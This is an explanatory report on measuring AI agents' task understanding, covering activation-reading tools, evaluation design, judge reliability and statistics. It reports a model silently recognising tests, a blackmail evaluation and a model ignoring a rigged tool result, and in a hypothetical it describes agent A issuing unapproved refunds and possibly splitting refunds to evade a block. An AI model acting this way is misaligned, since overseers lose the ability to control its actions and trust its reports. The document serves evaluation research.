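A probe can find only facts that someone has labelled. Researchers have therefore trained language models to describe activations in ordinary words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) does this with two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives a single activation (the full list of numbers at one layer and position) and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and predicts the numbers from it. Training rewards the pair for accurate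 reconstruction, so the verbaliser has to write a description that identifies the activation.

The researchers measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared error to the squared error from always guessing the average activation. At 0, the reconstruction is no better than that guess, and at 1 it is perfect. The pairs scored about 0.3 to 0.4 after learning from summaries of text, and later reached 0.6 to 0.8.

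Good reconstruction doesn't prove that the descriptions are true, because the two copies could develop a private code. Rewording a description should destroy such a code, but paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse. The researchers also checked the descriptions against facts they knew from the input. Accuracy improved during training, though not always by much. On one set of classification questions, it rose from 83% to 86%.

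The descriptions also contain many false statements about the text the model was reading. When the model read a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about general themes were right more often than statements about specific details, and that a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring positions. They could check only statements about the input, so the error rate for statements about the model's own reasoning is unknown.

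The best available check on those statements is an intervention. The researchers edited a description, ran the old and new versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", changing the description to refer to a mouse redirected the rhyme about half the time. That might only show that the edit made the word "mouse" more likely. In a better test, the model was asked for an odd number, but a note in its instructions indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd numbers much more common, although the edit included no instruction to give one.

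An activation oracle answers a specific question about an activation, such as whether the model has noticed that someone is testing it. This suits an evaluator who knows what to ask, but the oracle may guess the answer from the question. In tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, rewording the question changed scores by about 10%, and the oracles sometimes invented confident explanations. The Jacobian lens lists words associated with an activation at a middle layer, based on how small changes to that activation affect later processing. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report preliminary results from a version that more reliably identifies the intermediate values in a model's reasoning.

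These tools are of practical use to developers because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* on December 3, 2026, that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved, partly for this reason, from trying to explain networks completely to safety work with results expected within 18 months. The team considers methods that inspect activations useful for catching problems the written record misses, but not yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

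### Uses in tests of task comprehension

These tools could help most where a system's answers and actions disagree. In one case from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. An evaluator couldn't tell from the output alone whether the model had misread the result, corrected it or never used it. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer. A separate method, which traces how internal features contribute to an output, supported this account.

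Descriptions can also show how a model interprets its setting. The researchers checked descriptions at 50 sampled positions in each response for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised a test. The signs appeared in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions showed such signs, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. But in a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the descriptions showed fewer signs than the model's own writing, partly because 50 positions can easily miss a short passage. The percentages are therefore better for comparing tests than for estimating how often a model recognises one.

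Unlike a state query, a description can't prompt the model to look up the state. The verbaliser receives only one activation from the moment of action, so it has less opportunity to work out anything new, but it can still guess. An evaluator could measure this guessing by giving it activations from other histories of the same task and checking how often its descriptions match the original history's true state.

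The main obstacle is that the descriptions are most often wrong about specific details, such as which of four files is locked, and a task's state usually consists of such details. A probe works better for a known fact with labels from replay. Descriptions are more useful for finding something that nobody thought to label, such as an answer the model settled on too early. The evaluator can then train a probe for that fact and edit the fact in the model's activations to see whether the model's action changes to match. All of this requires access to activations, which outsiders have only for open models unless a developer grants it.

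## Combining the measures into one evaluation

An evaluator who can't see a model's activations can still run all the behavioural tests. They work best in combination, because each leaves open an explanation that another can rule out. For example, an agent may answer state queries correctly but not act on its answers, or it may keep every limit without ever having had a reason to break one.

### Writing the task down

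Suppose a theatre is considering an agent for its ticket office. The evaluator starts by writing down what the task consists of:

- The state is whether each seat is free, held or sold, and for whom, along with any refunds that a manager has approved.
- The agent can hold, sell, release or refund a seat. A held seat becomes free again after four turns unless the customer pays. A second clerk sells seats for the same performance, so the state can change without the agent doing anything.
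- The goal is that the customer ends up with the right seats and has paid the right price.
- The limit is that any refund over £50 needs a manager's approval.

The evaluator then writes a program that stores this state and applies these rules. The program can run new episodes, and it can replay a log to find the true state at any moment. Replaying some real sales first will show whether the program works. The evaluator should also run an agent that does nothing on every episode, because an episode that this agent passes can't test anything. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, reports that agents that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline booking tasks. Such tasks lack what *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) calls task validity, because an agent can succeed without the ability being tested. A test also needs outcome validity, which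 means that the check passes an agent if and only if it completed the task.

The choice of measures depends on what the theatre wants to claim.

| Claim | Measure |
|---|---|
| The agent knows which seats are free | State queries about seats whose last recorded status is out of date |
| It foresees what an action will do | Predictions of every fact that the next action will change |
| It takes account of changes | The difference in action between two copies, only one of which hears that a seat's status has changed |
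| It keeps the limit | Unapproved refunds, among successful episodes and among all episodes |

If customers often change their minds, the evaluator would add detours like those in the taxi tests.

The evaluator should set the pass marks before seeing any results. Suppose the theatre requires 85% on state queries and wants to be confident that no more than 5% of successful sales break the limit. If the system then scores 83% on state queries, it is easy to find a reason why that is close enough. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), a study of benchmark scores, held to its pass mark in a similar case. Its plan required a statistic to fall by at least 15 percentage points. The statistic fell by 14.9, and Zhu reported the test as failed.

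People should attempt the same episodes. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving them the same instructions, response format and tools as the system, and sampling widely among adults with at least an upper secondary education. For this job, newly trained clerks are a more useful comparison. If most of them also get a state query wrong, the question may be ambiguous, or the history may not contain the answer.

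### Two agents with the same score

Agents A and B each attempt the same 100 episodes once. Each episode includes three state queries, which go to separate copies of the agent. Every query asks whether a particular seat is free, and the correct answer is yes half the time. All the figures are invented.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | New clerks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right final result | 80% | 80% | 88% |
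| State queries answered correctly | 95% | 65% | 93% |
| Effects of an action fully predicted | 90% | 55% | 86% |
| Update sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Successful episodes that broke the limit | 30% | 2.5% | 5% |

Update sensitivity is the measure from the file-lock experiment, with a maximum of 1.

The final scores are equal because they don't measure how each agent succeeds. B often loses track of which seats are free, but the booking software rejects any attempt to sell a taken seat, so B tries others until one works. A tracks the seats accurately but often refunds more than £50 without asking, and the final check covers only the seats and the money, not whether A asked.

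A's profile supports using it on busy evenings only if the payment software blocks unapproved refunds. The evaluator should rerun the episodes with that block in place, because A might get round it by splitting an £80 refund into two of £40. B's profile supports using it only in quiet periods, when nobody else is selling and the software still rejects taken seats. Giving B an up-to-date seating plan before each action might let it do more, but the evaluator should test this too, because the file-lock agents often misused an accurate table.

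### Chance, success and combined scores

Random guessing gets half the state queries right, so the raw scores may make B look better informed than it is. Correcting for guessing puts the scores on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A's 95% becomes 0.90, and B's 65% becomes (0.65 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.30. The correction assumes that an agent guesses at random when it doesn't know the answer. If B instead repeats the last status in the history, then it knew 65% of the answers, because that status is always wrong on these questions and B could not have got any right by luck. Questions about seats whose recorded status is still correct would help distinguish the two cases. An agent that repeats the record would get nearly all of them right, while one that guesses would still score about 65%.

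A broke the limit in 24 of its 80 successful episodes and B in 2 of 80. A therefore completed 56 of the 100 episodes correctly and within the limit, and B completed 78. The evaluator should report these totals as well as the rates among successes, because an agent that gives up whenever the limit is an obstacle would have a perfect rate among successes. The other measures are also worth calculating for successful episodes alone. B got 163 of 240 state queries right in its successful episodes, or 68%, only slightly more than its overall 65%, so its successes evidently depended little on knowing the seats.

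Requiring an agent to pass every test in an episode lowers its score, as it did in PotARCin. Suppose a later version of A passes each of five tests in 90% of episodes. If its failures are independent, it passes all five in only

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

of episodes. The actual figure could be as low as 50%, if no two failures occur in the same episode, or as high as 90%, if they always coincide. If the agent passes everything in 78 of 100 episodes, its 50 failures are concentrated in the other 22, and the evaluator should look for what those episodes have in common.

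### How precise the figures are

An agent that has lost track of the seats will probably get the next question wrong too, so the three queries in one episode are not independent evidence. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) deals with this by resampling whole tasks. For the theatre, a program draws 100 episodes at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the scores from both agents' results on those episodes. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Using the same episodes for both agents in each draw, as Yang and Hou did with the models they compared, also accounts for some episodes being hard for every agent.

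If B's 300 answers were independent, its 65% would have a margin of error of 5.4 points. In *ClawsBench* (2026), repeated trials of the same task had a correlation of 0.48. With the same correlation between the three answers in an episode, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (3 − 1) × 0.48 = 1.96,

and the margin of error grows by the square root of that, to 7.6 points. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), which ran 15 tasks five times each, reports a similar effect. Intervals that treat every attempt as independent were typically about 1.5 times narrower.

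The textbook formula for confidence intervals can fail when events are rare. It gives B's violation rate as 2.5% plus or minus 3.4 points, a range that includes impossible negative rates. Wilson's method, which works better for small counts, gives 0.7% to 8.7%. Although B's observed rate is half the permitted 5%, this range extends above 5%, so B hasn't met the theatre's requirement and the evaluator needs more episodes. Even if B had no violations in 100 successful sales, its true rate could still be about 3%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using the textbook formula, which relies on the central limit theorem, for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. In its tests on grouped questions, only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups gave reliable intervals at every sample size.

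### Reporting a profile

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured 15 models in 12 ways besides accuracy and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. One of their measures is consistency. For each task it is

(2*p* − 1)²,

where *p* is the share of repeated runs that succeed. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that always completes the same 80 of 100 episodes has an average consistency of 1, while an agent with an 80% chance on every episode has 0.36. Both have a final-output score of 80%, but the theatre could keep the consistent agent away from the sales it can't handle.

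Rabanser and colleagues combine consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall score but leave safety out. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of a violation's probability and its average severity, so an agent that causes a catastrophe in 1% of runs still scores 0.99. Averaging this score with the others would hide the danger further, so they treat safety as a hard constraint. *ClawsBench* also keeps safety scores separate. In the three models that Cao and colleagues compared, adherence to procedure was unrelated to success, efficiency or how well the agent served the customer, so none of those measures could replace it.

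### Tasks without a simulator

Writing a simulator is practical for a seating plan but not for much of the work people give to agents. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) uses language models instead, for shopping and account management at the payments company PayPal. Each test starts from a written scenario that specifies the user's goal, the initial facts, the expected final state and the expected behaviour. Language models play the user and the tools. After each tool call, another model, the state tracker, reads the whole history and infers what a real database would now contain, a record called the proxy state. The tracker changes an entry only if the tool reported success. At the end, a judge model compares the final proxy state and the conversation with the scenario.

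The tracker rereads the history each time instead of updating its previous answer, so an early mistake need not carry over. Three people checked 50 intermediate states and judged 92% correct by majority vote. With so few checks, the true rate could be anywhere from about 81% to 97%. An evaluator could grade answers to state queries against the tracker's proxy state, but an agent that is always right might then appear wrong up to 8% of the time. A person should check the cases where the agent and the tracker disagree, though this will miss any mistakes they share.

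Chuang and colleagues report over 90% agreement between their judges and people. Across 50 conversations, two human experts and the judge all agreed only 82.7% of the time about whether the agent had achieved the goal. The higher figure may be an average that includes two easier questions: whether the simulated tools had made something up, and whether the simulated user had. Agreement on those was 94.7%, but made-up content appeared in only about 1% of conversations, so a judge that never reported any would probably agree with people almost as often.

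With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the success rates of all five agents were 5 to 12 points lower, but their ranking stayed the same. A pass mark chosen with one judge may therefore not suit another.

Predicting the new state is much harder for a language model without a tool's report. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the current state, an action and the code that carries it out, and asked for the tool's reply and the next state. When the action changed nothing, every model got the state right at least 97% of the time. When it made three to six changes, DeepSeek V3.2 got the whole state right only 8.5% of the time, although its reply was right 76.5% of the time. An agent in such a simulation would usually see a normal reply while the records behind it were wrong. The models could probably do better in easier conditions, since they answered without extended reasoning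 and some values, such as clock times, may have been impossible to predict.

### When the judge misreads the task

A judge can also be wrong about what counts as success. In one case in *EVIDENT* (2026), two of three judge models rejected a correct answer because the agent had not opened a page they expected it to use. In another, the judges rejected accurate claims about a table because details in its photo had been lost before they saw the evidence. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) describes the opposite error. A user asked an agent to buy cereal, and the agent only added it to the cart, but the judge accepted this as success.

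The judge in *EVIDENT* agreed with people on about 90% of runs. How strong that agreement is depends on how often runs succeed. If a judge and a person each pass 80% of the ticket-office episodes, they will agree 68% of the time by chance (0.8² + 0.2²), and 90% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.69. Caban proposes a minimum of 0.80, on a closely related scale, for scores that decide whether to deploy a system. In Caban's survey, 26 of the 55 papers on evaluating agents reported no chance-corrected agreement.

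A judge's errors can also vary between agents. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, had three models judge 35 agents' solutions to 250 programming problems and compared the verdicts with software test results. On the same problems, the judges accepted failed solutions from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than from the weaker half. On customer-service tasks, one judge reversed a nine-point gap between two agents because it penalised a habit that the benchmark's check does not count. The habit may have deserved a penalty, but the judge was no longer applying the benchmark's definition of success.

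An evaluator might try to measure a judge's errors on one agent and correct for them on the next. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of A's successes and 30% of its failures. With a true success rate of 80%, A gets a pass in 78% of episodes, and the evaluator can recover the true rate:

(0.78 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.80.

Suppose a new version of A also succeeds 80% of the time, but its failures are more convincing and the judge accepts 40% of them. The judge passes 80% of episodes, which the old correction turns into 83%. The new version appears to be two points better before the correction and more than three points better after it, although its true success rate is the same. In Li's programming data, where the judges were much worse at telling success from failure, this kind of correction raised the average error in comparing two versions from 3.8 points to 19.5.

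Li recommends checking a sample of current outputs from both versions against tests or human judgement. With 80 tasks checked this way, adding the judge's verdicts narrowed the interval by only about 5%, so the judge saved little work. Judges may be more useful for screening. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) could rarely guarantee the reliability of a judge's approvals with a realistic number of human labels. Its guarantees mostly covered rejections, which would let people skip many failures and check the apparent successes.

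### Whether the scores measure understanding

A test can produce accurate scores and still lack construct validity, which is the degree to which it measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers on language-model benchmarks and found that 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 32.4% included a comparison with people. These percentages are approximate because reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately.

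Measures of the same ability should agree with one another more than with measures of different abilities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. Reasoning benchmarks often agreed with knowledge benchmarks as closely as with each other. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared concept did.

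The ticket-office tests could have the same fault. State queries and questions about refunds might rank agents alike only because both ask for a yes-or-no answer. To find out, the evaluator could give a few dozen models both kinds of question in two formats, yes-or-no and free text. If yes-or-no state queries rank the models more like free-text state queries than like yes-or-no questions about refunds, format isn't the main influence on the rankings.

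Measures may also agree only because strong models do better at nearly everything. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) found that the dominant factor in one leaderboard's scores was apparently a stand-in for model size. Separating size from ability gave estimates that better predicted scores on other benchmarks.

The answer can also depend on how validity is tested. Zhu examined 12 benchmarks, including four meant to represent paid professional work, and found that those four did not form a statistically distinct group. Yet several underlying factors predicted scores on a left-out professional benchmark better than a single factor did with linear methods, but worse with methods based on decision trees.

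The theatre profile is useful if it predicts failures that the final score doesn't. To test this, the evaluator could write down a forecast that B's success rate will fall much further than A's when the second clerk sells twice as many seats, then run those episodes. If both rates fall equally, the state queries have added little. Few measures of task understanding have passed a test like this. Counting capacity, for example, correlates with METR's time horizon, but adding it to general capability did not reliably improve predictions of the time horizon.

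### What asking and training change

There is little direct evidence on whether a state query changes what a language model does next, but indirect evidence suggests that it could. In *Gecko* (2026), an agent first tries its tool calls in a simulation that tracks the task's state and gives feedback. A successful plan then guides its work with the real tools. Information about the state can therefore improve an agent's actions, and the query might lead the agent to work out that information for itself.

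Sending questions to copies avoids the problem and also lets the evaluator measure the questions' effect. The evaluator runs the episodes again with the questions and answers left in the agent's own history. If B's final score rises from 80% to 90%, the questions help, and the theatre could make them a permanent part of the job. The higher score would apply only when B is asked the questions.

Training on a measure changes what a high score means. Bean and colleagues warn that when researchers keep choosing methods that do well on a popular benchmark, those methods gradually become suited to that benchmark. Training directly on the benchmark does this faster. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu and colleagues trained a small, four-billion-parameter model to predict next states, and it beat all seven large models at getting the state right. That score does not show that the small model is more capable in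 general.

Training on conversations selected by a judge can still produce real gains. Chuang and colleagues trained a Qwen model on GPT-5 conversations that their judge had scored as successful. The model's success rate on new scenarios rose from 66% to 77%. It also rose from 54% to 72% with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, so the model had not only learned to satisfy one judge. Heavier optimisation is riskier. Li cites work by Gao and colleagues in which training against a fixed scoring model kept raising the score after true quality had begun to fall.

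An evaluator can guard against this by keeping some measures out of training. Suppose B's developer trains it on state queries and its accuracy rises from 65% to 95%. If its update sensitivity stays at 0.15, B has learned to answer the questions but still doesn't use the answers when it acts. If its update sensitivity also rises, on events unlike those in training, the evaluator has much better reason to think its task model has improved. Once the developer trains on update sensitivity too, the evaluator will need a new measure.
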